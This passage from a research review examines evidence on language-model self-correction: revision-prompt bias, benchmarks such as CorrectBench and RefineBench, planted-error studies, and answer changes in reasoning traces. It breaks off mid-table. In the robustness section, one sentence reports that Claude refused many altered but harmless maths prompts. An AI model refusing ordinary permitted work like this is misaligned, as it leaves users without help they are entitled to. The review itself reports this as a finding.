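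Kamoi and colleagues found the same fault elsewhere in their survey of the field. In some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples in the first prompt had the wrong labels, while the revision prompts gave proper instructions. Studies of toxic language often asked for harmless text only at the revision stage.

Their conditions for a fair test depend on what the researchers want to claim:

- To show that a model can correct itself unaided, the same model must produce and revise the answers with the same information, and the first prompt must be as good as the researchers can make it.
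- To show that a model can correct itself with outside help, the first answer must also have the benefit of that help wherever possible. A system that searches the web only when it revises fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. A system that runs its own code passes, because there is nothing to run until it has written a program.
- To show that revision beats other methods, the comparison must include strong baselines, such as self-consistency, at a comparable cost. The first answers need not be strong in this case, since only the final results matter.

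None of the three allows oracle labels. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring feedback quality directly, for example by how accurately the feedback detects errors.

By these standards, they found no convincing evidence up to 2024 that prompted models could correct themselves in general. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the player can check an answer with one line of arithmetic.

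### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

A revision prompt can also bias a test against the model. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that Huang and colleagues' request to find problems pushes a model to abandon right answers. One CommonSenseQA question asks where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". Asked to find problems, it noted that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only whether its original answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

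Liu and colleagues compared three sets of revision prompts on six benchmarks. One set asked the model to find problems, another asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the neutral set used none of these words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
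|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

With the neutral prompts, accuracy no longer fell, but it rose only 0.6 to 1.1 points above that of the first answers. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, a gain of one question out of 1,221.

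To explain the role of temperature, Liu and colleagues treat the review as a yes-or-no verdict on the first answer. If the model would approve the answer with probability $\alpha$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it approves with probability

$$\frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the model approves 70 percent of the time at temperature 1, 84 percent at 0.5 and always as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore stops chance from overturning the more likely verdict. This helps only if that verdict is right, since otherwise the model will give the wrong one every time.

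In their experiments, a higher temperature reduced GPT-3.5's gains from revision, even when they kept the first answers fixed, but it made little difference to GPT-4-Turbo. They attribute this to the order in which the models review an answer. GPT-3.5 tends to give its verdict first and justify it afterwards, while GPT-4-Turbo reasons first and then almost just copies its conclusion into the verdict.

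Temperature can't account for the whole disagreement, because Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero. One of their prompts asked the model to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds with this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a point below its first answers on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question in each sample. Liu and colleagues, using the same version of the model and their neutral prompts, found it half a point above on both. Despite the papers' opposite titles, their results for this model nearly agree, and a neutrally worded review made almost no difference. Llama-2, however, fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent on GSM8K with the same neutral request to verify and explain.

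Liu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the small gains come from correcting errors. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning, and 75.92 percent after it reviewed those answers, reasoning before it gave each verdict. It also scored 75.92 percent with no review when the first prompt asked for an explanation. The review may have helped only by making the model reason, which the first prompt could have done on its own.

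The largest gains Liu and colleagues report may partly reflect unusually low scores on the first answers. In the Qwen 2.5 family, neutral revision added an average of 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 11.7 for the 14-billion one, and they tentatively suggest that larger models correct themselves better. But the 14-billion model's first answers on GSM8K scored 74.5 percent, compared with 85.2 for the 3-billion model. Something other than ability, such as the format of the answers, probably lowered the larger model's score, and even the "find problems" prompt raised it to 86.2.

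### More methods on more benchmarks

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the intrinsic methods' average accuracy across models on four datasets, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and MATH (competition problems). In CoVe (chain-of-verification), the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and then revises the draft.

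| Method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 75.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 92.0 | 78.0 | 16.5 | 72.6 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 76.3 | 20.0 | 74.9 |
| CoVe | 92.2 | 78.5 | 37.4 | 79.3 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.1 | 40.7 | 81.8 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 63.9 | 19.3 | 65.0 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction brings significant gains, particularly on complex tasks, but their results vary by method. RCI, which Huang and colleagues had also tested, barely changed accuracy on GSM8K and MATH and lowered it by 3.7 points on CommonSenseQA. CoVe and Self-Refine did better, but on GSM8K a single prompt to reason step by step raised accuracy as much as either one. On MATH, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy while CoVe and Self-Refine raised it, so something other than step-by-step reasoning must explain their gains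 there.

The summary row in CorrectBench makes self-correction look better than it is. It averages the intrinsic methods with the ones that use outside tools. On five of the seven datasets, it also leaves out Reflexion without tools, which had the worst results on most of them. Including it changes the average effect on CommonSenseQA from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.8.

The largest gains, about 19 points for CoVe and 22 for Self-Refine, are on GPQA. The usual version of GPQA has four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent, but the plain prompt averaged 18.6 percent and Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.9. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, many first answers must have failed for some reason other than lack of knowledge, and the second response may have fixed that problem.

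CorrectBench also reports repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe. On GPQA, the model repaired 31.6 percent of its wrong answers and damaged 8.1 percent of its right ones. The rates were 36.0 and 8.0 percent on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, and 52.1 and 6.7 percent on HotpotQA. The repair rate was higher than the damage rate on all three, but the net gain also depends on initial accuracy, which was 32 percent on GPQA, 81 on AQUA and 88 on HotpotQA. If the rates apply at those levels, the net-gain formula gives about 19 points on GPQA and less than half a point on each of the other two.

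### Open-ended tasks and checklists

Most of these benchmarks have short answers that are either right or wrong, but people often ask models to revise essays, legal analyses and other long texts. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including university essay questions from South Korea, questions from the California bar exam, and maths and statistics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. One item for an essay on hate crimes is whether the response correctly identifies the phenomenon that a passage describes. GPT-4.1 judges every item, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and considered 96 percent of them appropriate.

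In the unguided condition, the model can revise its response over up to five turns and decides when to stop. In the guided condition, it also receives the checklist items that its last response failed. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models this way. For two of the models, they added a condition in which the model received the whole checklist but not which items its response had passed or failed. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed.

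| Model | First response | Unguided, turn 5 | Whole checklist, turn 5 | Failed items, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Without guidance, none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points, and 20 got worse. When told which items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 98.4 percent, compared with 20.8 percent when it had no guidance.

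In guided refinement, the model receives the items its answer failed as external feedback, so the test does not measure intrinsic self-correction. Because these items come straight from the marking scheme, they are close to an oracle label. A score of 98.4 percent shows that a model can carry out a list of requested changes.

Lee and colleagues take the whole-checklist results as evidence that models can fix their answers but can't identify what needs fixing. This is plausible, but the experiment has the same weakness as CommonGen-Hard. The checklist includes what the examiner wants, and the first prompt did not. Gemini might have scored far above 29.5 percent on its first response if it had seen the checklist. For most problems, models also drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then revised the draft, so some items may give away part of the solution. A fairer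 comparison would put the checklist in the first prompt and then measure how much revision improves the answer.

The strict pass rule may also hide some progress, because a response that goes from failing five items to failing one still counts as a failure. Even so, the pattern was similar when models received half of the checklist items. They fixed most of what those items covered and continued to struggle with the rest.

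The small unguided gains may be partly because models reason less on later turns. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were 69.7 percent shorter after the first turn, and signs of checking and correction became much rarer. On a problem about throwing balls into boxes, for example, the model tried several approaches on the first turn, but by the third it mostly confirmed that its solution was consistent and needed no changes.

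### Tasks where answers are easy to check

Stav and colleagues published the most favourable recent results in June 2026. They chose tasks where they expected revision to help, and tested five models at temperature zero. The tasks were SAT, BBEH, three word games, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. They scored BBEH's multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately, which makes 35 combinations of model and task. Revision raised the score in 31 of these, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant.

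SAT had the largest gains. Mistral Large rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6 to 92.7. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the formulas. Finding an assignment that satisfies 40 clauses is hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. A model can therefore get something like external feedback by checking its own answer.

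On HLE, where a model has little to check its answers against, Claude Haiku 4.5's revision was not very different from answering again from scratch. Its accuracy rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent, which was not a significant change. It changed 17 of its 22 right answers (77 percent) to wrong ones and corrected 12.4 percent of its wrong answers. If its second answers had been unrelated to its first, those rates would have been 86.5 and 13.5 percent.

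To test whether revision helps more when answers are easier to check, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH from 1 to 100 for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. The average accuracy gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning. Movie recommendations scored low on both, and revision lowered accuracy on them by 4.3 points. Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, fit the pattern less well. They had the largest gain (16.2 points) but a verification score of only 36. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Mistral Large, the correlation between gain and ease of verification was weak and not significant.

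The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the BBEH results. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task. But the initial prompts asked for a single letter on multiple-choice questions and an exact short string or number on open-ended ones, and only the revision prompts said that the model could think step by step. Gains might therefore come from permission to reason. If so, they should be largest on tasks that need the most reasoning. The 0.54 correlation fits that pattern, but self-correction could also produce it.

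HLE avoids this problem because its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved on HLE, by 1.2 to 7.0 points, but the gains were significant only for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

### Why the findings differ

The wording of the prompt can reverse a result for the same model and questions. On one part of Big Bench, a collection of varied tasks, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's score fell from 83.3 percent to 50.8 when it was asked to find problems in its answers, but rose to 88.8 with the neutral prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied failures of this kind in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models and found that a request for revision can make a model waver between answers and bias its responses even to simple factual questions. Repeating the original question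 reduced the problem, which suggests that the request had drawn the model's attention away from the question.

The gain from unguided revision also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13.4 points on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, but only 0.8 on RefineBench. AIME24 has just 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points is about four problems. A difference between the tasks would still make sense, because a model can recalculate the single numerical answer to a competition problem, while a legal essay can fail by omitting a point the writer never considered.

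RefineBench offers the clearest comparison between models because it gave every model the same problems and instructions. Nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models improved their answers without guidance, compared with 5 of the other 23 models. Conclusions drawn from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 may therefore be too pessimistic about newer models. However, the improvements were small, and none of the studies here covers the strongest models of late 2026.

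Most of the positive results also lack a compute-matched baseline. Stav and colleagues leave self-consistency to future work. The main comparisons in Liu and colleagues, CorrectBench and RefineBench are between revised answers and first answers or a single step-by-step answer, not fresh attempts given the same compute. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses only in a separate test of debate between copies of a model. The missing baseline matters less for their main result, since accuracy fell even though the model made up to five calls instead of one.

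The gains can require many more tokens. On MATH, Tie and colleagues found that plain answers used an average of 791 tokens and scored 68.5 percent, while CoVe used 2,019 and scored 75.0 percent. Step-by-step answers used 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5 percent, so CoVe's advantage at a similar token count was about eight problems out of 150. The comparison does not show what a vote among two or three plain answers would have scored.

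## What does planting an error in a model's reasoning reveal?

Natural errors are hard to study because strong models make few of them, each model makes different ones, and someone has to work out where each error begins. Experimenters who plant errors know where each one is, can show every model the same one, and can produce as many as they need.

For example, the experimenter takes a correct solution to the gift-bag problem, changes the 12 bags to 14, deletes everything after that number and has the model continue. The model will answer 28 dollars if it carries on from 14, but it can still reach the correct answer of 24 dollars if it recalculates the number of bags.

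Most experiments of this kind follow similar steps:

1. Choose problems with known answers, preferably ones that the model already solves, so that the planted error is the likely cause of any wrong answer.
2. Take a correct solution and split it into steps.
3. Make one step wrong. A program can change a digit, or another model can write a plausible mistake.
4. Delete the later steps and put the rest in the model's own turn, so that the model continues it as its own work. Many commercial services don't allow this, so most of the evidence comes from open models.
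5. Score the continuation by its final answer, by whether it names the error, or by whether the next step is right.
6. Repeat the test with the correct step left in place, as a control.

Experimenters can also plant faults outside the reasoning, for example in the output of an agent's tools.

### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

A model may leave a planted error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; since revised) separates these causes by placing the same error in the model's own turn in one condition and in the user's message in the other. For example, when the model's turn began by answering that 1 + 1 is 3, the model ended its turn there, but when the user's message contained the same answer, the model replied that it was incorrect and gave 2.

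The benchmark has three sets of errors. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the sum above. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder maths solutions with real errors made by a language model other than the one under test. Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning traces and counted how often each reached the correct final answer.

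Write $A_{\text{own}}$ for accuracy when the error is in the model's turn and $A_{\text{user}}$ for accuracy when it is in the user's. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

and sets it to zero if $A_{\text{user}}$ is zero. On GSM8K-SC, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4 percent of the time with the error in the user's turn and 65.5 percent with the error in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 65.5/97.4, or 33 percent. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.1 and 2.0 percent, a blind spot of 89 percent. The gap in accuracy was twice as large for Claude (32 points against 16), but the blind spot was much larger for Llama because the formula measures the share of corrections lost. It needs to be read alongside the two accuracies.

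The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which would leave about 7 percent. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
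| Error in the user's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

This is good evidence that the models could have reached many of the answers they missed, but weaker evidence that they failed to recognise the errors. After a complete wrong answer in its own turn, a model can stop. A user's message requires a new response, in which the model may solve the problem again without examining the mistake. "Wait" also prevents the model from stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the text's position, and limits the conclusion accordingly.

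An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the model's computation depends on whether the error is in the user's turn or its own. Tsui measured how the model's activations differed between these two cases, then shifted them towards the pattern for user text while leaving the error in the model's turn. Accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent after a random shift of the same size. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

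Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several datasets used to train models without long reasoning traces, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two datasets generated by reasoning models it contains 30 to 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76 percent. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent when the error was in the user's turn. That fall also shrank the blind spot, which would have been 44 percent instead of 35 if accuracy on errors in the user's turn had stayed at 65.2 percent.

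Reasoning models, which often question earlier text without a prompt, had small or even negative blind spots. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7 percent with its reasoning mode off, 84.3 percent with it on, and 86.8 percent with it off and "Wait" added.

### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more roles and scored responses differently. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a block of the model's own reasoning, then asked the model to audit its reasoning and correct any errors. In the other conditions, they also copied the claim, character for character, into a user message, a calculator's response, or a block labelled "memory" in the system message. They used 30 problems for each of 12 combinations of model and task. Another model judged whether the response explicitly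 identified the claim as wrong.

The significant increases from an outside label ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. At least one label helped significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The problems were chosen because the model had not corrected the planted claim when nobody asked it to check, so these figures don't estimate how often models miss errors in general.

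For the maths problems with the two largest models, Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers. The table gives percentages.

| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly | Llama 3.3 70B names the error | Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Copy in a user message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
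| Copy in a tool response | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Copy in a memory block | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

No label significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers. With the claim only in its own reasoning, Llama never named the error but still answered 70 percent of the problems correctly. The models had mostly recalculated the result without mentioning the false claim. With the memory block, Llama named 26 of the 30 errors but answered four fewer problems correctly. The labels could still be useful where a person needs to know that a step was wrong, for instance because another program has already used its result.

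Copying the claim also draws attention to it, so the outside label might not be responsible for the increase. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then named 23.3 percent of the errors, compared with 70 percent with the memory block, so repetition alone explains little of the increase.

However, the role label does not seem to explain the rest. Just putting the copy in square brackets raised the rate to 33.3 percent. When the nonsense word "xqzy" replaced "memory" in the system message, the rate was only 30.0 percent, although the role was the same. Most of the increase for this model therefore depended on the word "memory", or on its combination with the system role. Chen and colleagues recognise that the wording of the tag accounts for the decisive share of the effect, which fits poorly with their broader claim that the failure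 comes from role labels.

Other methods would also rank differently if they were scored on final answers rather than on whether the model names the error. On the same kind of problems, Self-Refine reduced how often Qwen2.5-72B named the error, from 30.0 to 6.7 percent, because the method tended to produce correct answers without mentioning the wrong step.

### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

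Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models reached the correct answer for only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for the models' own errors and for planted errors, all placed in the user's turn, for the two models tested on both.

| Source of the error | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
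|---|---|---|
| Planted in school maths (GSM8K-SC) | 65.2 | 89.5 |
| Made by another model (PRM800K-SC) | 18.1 | 57.6 |
| Made by the model itself (ProcessBench) | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| The same, without the two hardest problem sets | 12.4 | 12.5 |

The models corrected far fewer of their own errors than planted ones, even on the easier problem sets. A likely reason is that the two kinds of error come from different sets of problems. GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in problems whether or not the tested model could solve them, while a model's own errors come only from problems it got wrong. The model may lack the knowledge to solve those problems however they are presented.

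Tsui prefers planted errors because a model's own-turn accuracy on natural errors it left in its final answer is zero by definition. The blind-spot formula therefore gives 100 percent whenever the model corrects any of these errors in the user's turn. And when the model fails in both conditions, the experimenter can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or didn't use it. With planted errors, a success in the user's turn shows that the model can solve the problem.

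That argument justifies using planted errors to study why models fail, but not to estimate how often they fail. Tsui accepts that the 64.5 percent figure depends on the design, and treats 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even the lower bound is uncertain, because a model that answers a question again will sometimes get it right without recognising the earlier mistake. To rule this out, the comparison would need to include fresh attempts at the same questions.

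In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that learn to correct planted errors also correct natural ones. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a step flagging the mistake and then the correct step. They also trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only, and used that copy's mistakes as natural errors. They cut each test solution just after its first error, then checked whether the model flagged the mistake in the next step and corrected it in the one after.

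On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 percent of planted errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83 percent of planted errors and 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen recognised 78 percent of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of the planted ones. The training raised overall accuracy only a little, by less than 5 points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

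Unrealistic planted errors do not seem to explain why the models failed to learn to correct mistakes where they occur naturally, at least for multiplication. Wu and colleagues checked this by taking 100 natural errors from each twin and generating 10,000 planted errors for the same step. Between 95 and 99 percent of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, exactly as the model had written them.

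Where an error occurs probably matters more than what it looks like. If a program changes a digit in a sum that the model can do, the model can expose the mistake by redoing the sum, but redoing a sum that the model itself got wrong may produce the same wrong result. Consistent with this, when the models recognised an error but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the original step. These were very small models with narrow training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger ones. But the gap shows that a high score on planted errors, even realistic ones, does not establish that a model corrects its own.

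### Flawed steps in a reasoning trace

von Recum and colleagues planted disturbances in the traces of nine open reasoning models. They chose problems that all nine solved, cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, and changed the text there. Some changes were errors, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others were random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated train of thought. As controls, they also inserted a correct step by another model and rewrote the trace in different words. Each model then continued its trace eight times, and they counted a success if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer.

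Most models recovered almost every time. Recovery was weakest in the smallest model and after changes near the start of the trace. It depended mainly on which model continued the trace. When the researchers had one model continue another's trace, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97 to 99 percent of problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65 to 68 percent, whichever model had written the trace.

The harmless changes measure the effect of interference that introduces no error. QwQ-32B's traces were 8 percent longer than the originals after a correct step from another model and 16 percent longer after a wrong step, so only about half the extra length can be due to the error. Paraphrasing the trace caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. The paraphrases removed many of the model's expressions of doubt, and the model then continued in the same confident style. An experimenter who plants an error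 in a different style from the model's own may therefore be partly measuring the effect of the style.

Reasoning models look much less robust in other studies. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the conclusion of a correct solution to a competition problem as their first reasoning step, after removing the sentences that stated the answer. In a second version, they shifted any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.8 percent after the correct version and 28.5 percent after the altered one. Qwen3-8B scored 71.4 and 37.0 percent.

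Qwen3-8B failed on 63 percent of the altered versions, but it also failed on nearly 29 percent of the correct versions used as controls, so altering the number accounts for about 34 percentage points. The correct version could also contain the answer, so that gap combines the harm from a wrong hint with the benefit of a right one.

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, that compares a flawed opening with no opening. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the openings. They kept those from which this model could not reach the right answer directly, then removed any from which it or a 14-billion-parameter model recovered. This left 53 problems with one opening each. Most of the eight tested models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the flawed opening, or about two to six problems, while the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

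These losses are far smaller than the 66-point drop in the earlier experiment, even though the researchers had selected openings that led two models to wrong answers. Some LaBoR openings may not contain an error, because an opening counts as flawed if a model answers wrongly from it. One that is merely incomplete could qualify, and people labelled the errors in only two openings. Several differences probably explain why von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery. They used problems that every model could solve and usually changed a single step, while the LaBoR openings average 1,355 tokens on problems that the best model solved less than half the time.

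*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly even when a planted error has corrupted their reasoning. The paper's variants of this test help explain why. One ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so the model can't correct it before answering. Another hides the question, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from. If accuracy holds up under the first change but falls sharply under the second, the model was probably solving the problem again from the question.

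### Changing the problem instead of the reasoning

Other tests change the problem instead of the reasoning. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) rephrases problems, renames things in them, or adds distracting details or typing errors. When a model always solves a problem in its original form, the paper classifies that success by the largest drop in accuracy across the kinds of rewrite. The success is robust if this drop is at most 10 points and spurious if it is at least 25. For example, if a model scores 95 percent after renaming but 70 percent after a distracting detail, its largest drop is 30 points, so its success is spurious.

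*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed changes to the text of competition problems. The strongest of the eight models tested mostly handled the changes, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average, and some failed completely on certain changes.

These tests measure robustness rather than self-correction, and a drop in the score doesn't show whether the model noticed that something went wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticizes an earlier test on related grounds, for measuring how far the score moved but not how the model failed. Of these tests, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* comes closest to planting an error. In one version, it adds a contradictory premise to the problem, so the right response is to report that there is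 no solution. But the contradiction is in the question, so this tests whether a model detects someone else's mistake.

### Correct steps and false alarms

Several of the experiments above do not measure false alarms. Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error. Wu and colleagues did not penalise needless corrections as long as the corrected step was right. Chen and colleagues did not test correct claims, but suggest doing so as the next experiment.

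The omission matters most for the role labels. The published results don't show whether a label makes a model much better at telling wrong claims from correct ones or mainly makes it reject more claims of both kinds. Suppose a label raises the share of wrong claims a model rejects from 20 to 80 percent. The model has become much better at telling the two apart if it still rejects only 5 percent of correct claims, but it is mainly rejecting more claims overall if that share has risen from 5 to 65 percent.

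Chen and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because models rarely accepted false claims from outside. On problems it had already solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 percent of the time when it came from a user, a tool or a memory block. However, a model that rejected every outside claim would also produce this result. The low rate was also fragile, rising from 3.3 to 70 percent when the prompt told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

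A better test presents a correct version of each planted step in the same place, role and style. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) does part of this by having 13 models complete both a correct and an altered partial solution, and reporting the difference in accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues also include correct steps in their experiments, which show why words of doubt are a poor measure of detection. After one correct step, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on, which a search for "wait" would have counted as a detected error.

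They also tested whether adding "Wait" does harm when nothing is wrong. On logic problems, adding it after a correct step changed the success rate by less than 0.6 points on average. Adding it after a wrong step raised the rate by less than 1 point, and adding it after the start of an unrelated train of thought raised it by 7 to 21 points. An unnecessary "Wait" therefore did little harm to these reasoning models, although most were already close to a perfect score. Models without long reasoning traces, which gained the most from "Wait" in Self-Correction Bench, may react differently.

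False alarms matter more in use than in a test, because planting makes errors far more common than they normally are. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of wrong steps and 5 percent of correct ones. In a test where half the steps are wrong, 95 percent of its flags are justified. If only one step in 100 is wrong, then in 1,000 steps the model flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Only about 15 percent of its flags are then justified, and acting on any of the others could damage a correct solution.

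## Do reasoning models correct themselves while they think?

To find out how often reasoning models catch their own mistakes rather than planted ones, researchers look for changes of answer in ordinary traces. A long trace often states an answer several times before it ends. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, graded each of these candidate answers in three steps:

1. A language model reads the trace and marks every line that states an answer to the problem, without judging whether it is right.
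2. A program compares each marked answer with the correct one.
3. Each pair of consecutive answers goes into one of five classes: right then right, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, or two different wrong answers.

The text between two consecutive answers counts as one reflection. If a trace on the gift-bag problem gave $18, then $24, then $24 again, it would contain one correction and one confirmation. People checked 426 marked answers from 100 traces and accepted 94 percent.

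### Most reflections confirm the previous answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks. More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and in most cases less than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, while the text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens.

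Models could produce these figures and still repair many of their errors, because a right answer leaves nothing to correct. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems at the first try and reflects on every answer four times. In the first reflection it repairs 10 of its 20 errors, and after that it never changes an answer. Only 10 of the 400 reflections are corrections, so 97.5 percent are confirmations, but the repair rate is 50 percent.

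Kang and colleagues also used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated an answer. This saved 30 percent of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. On Math500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent, which more than doubled the share of wrong answers. Some of the loss may have come from the detector stopping the model too early.

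Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, take a harsher view of solutions after the first. They compared the first full solution in a trace with the later ones, using five open models on competition maths and science questions. Excluding cases where both were right, the first solution was wrong and the later one right in 0.9 to 7.1 percent of cases, and the first was right and the later one wrong in 13.0 to 21.2 percent. Because this excludes the cases where a right solution stayed right, the percentages don't show how often a right first solution was followed by a wrong one. A wrong later solution also does harm only if the model adopts it, and in the traces that Kang and colleagues studied, final answers were better than first ones.

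In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final answers of eleven newer models on 400 rebus puzzles, which hint at a word or phrase through pictures, sounds and the arrangement of characters. All of them improved, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | First answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
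| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
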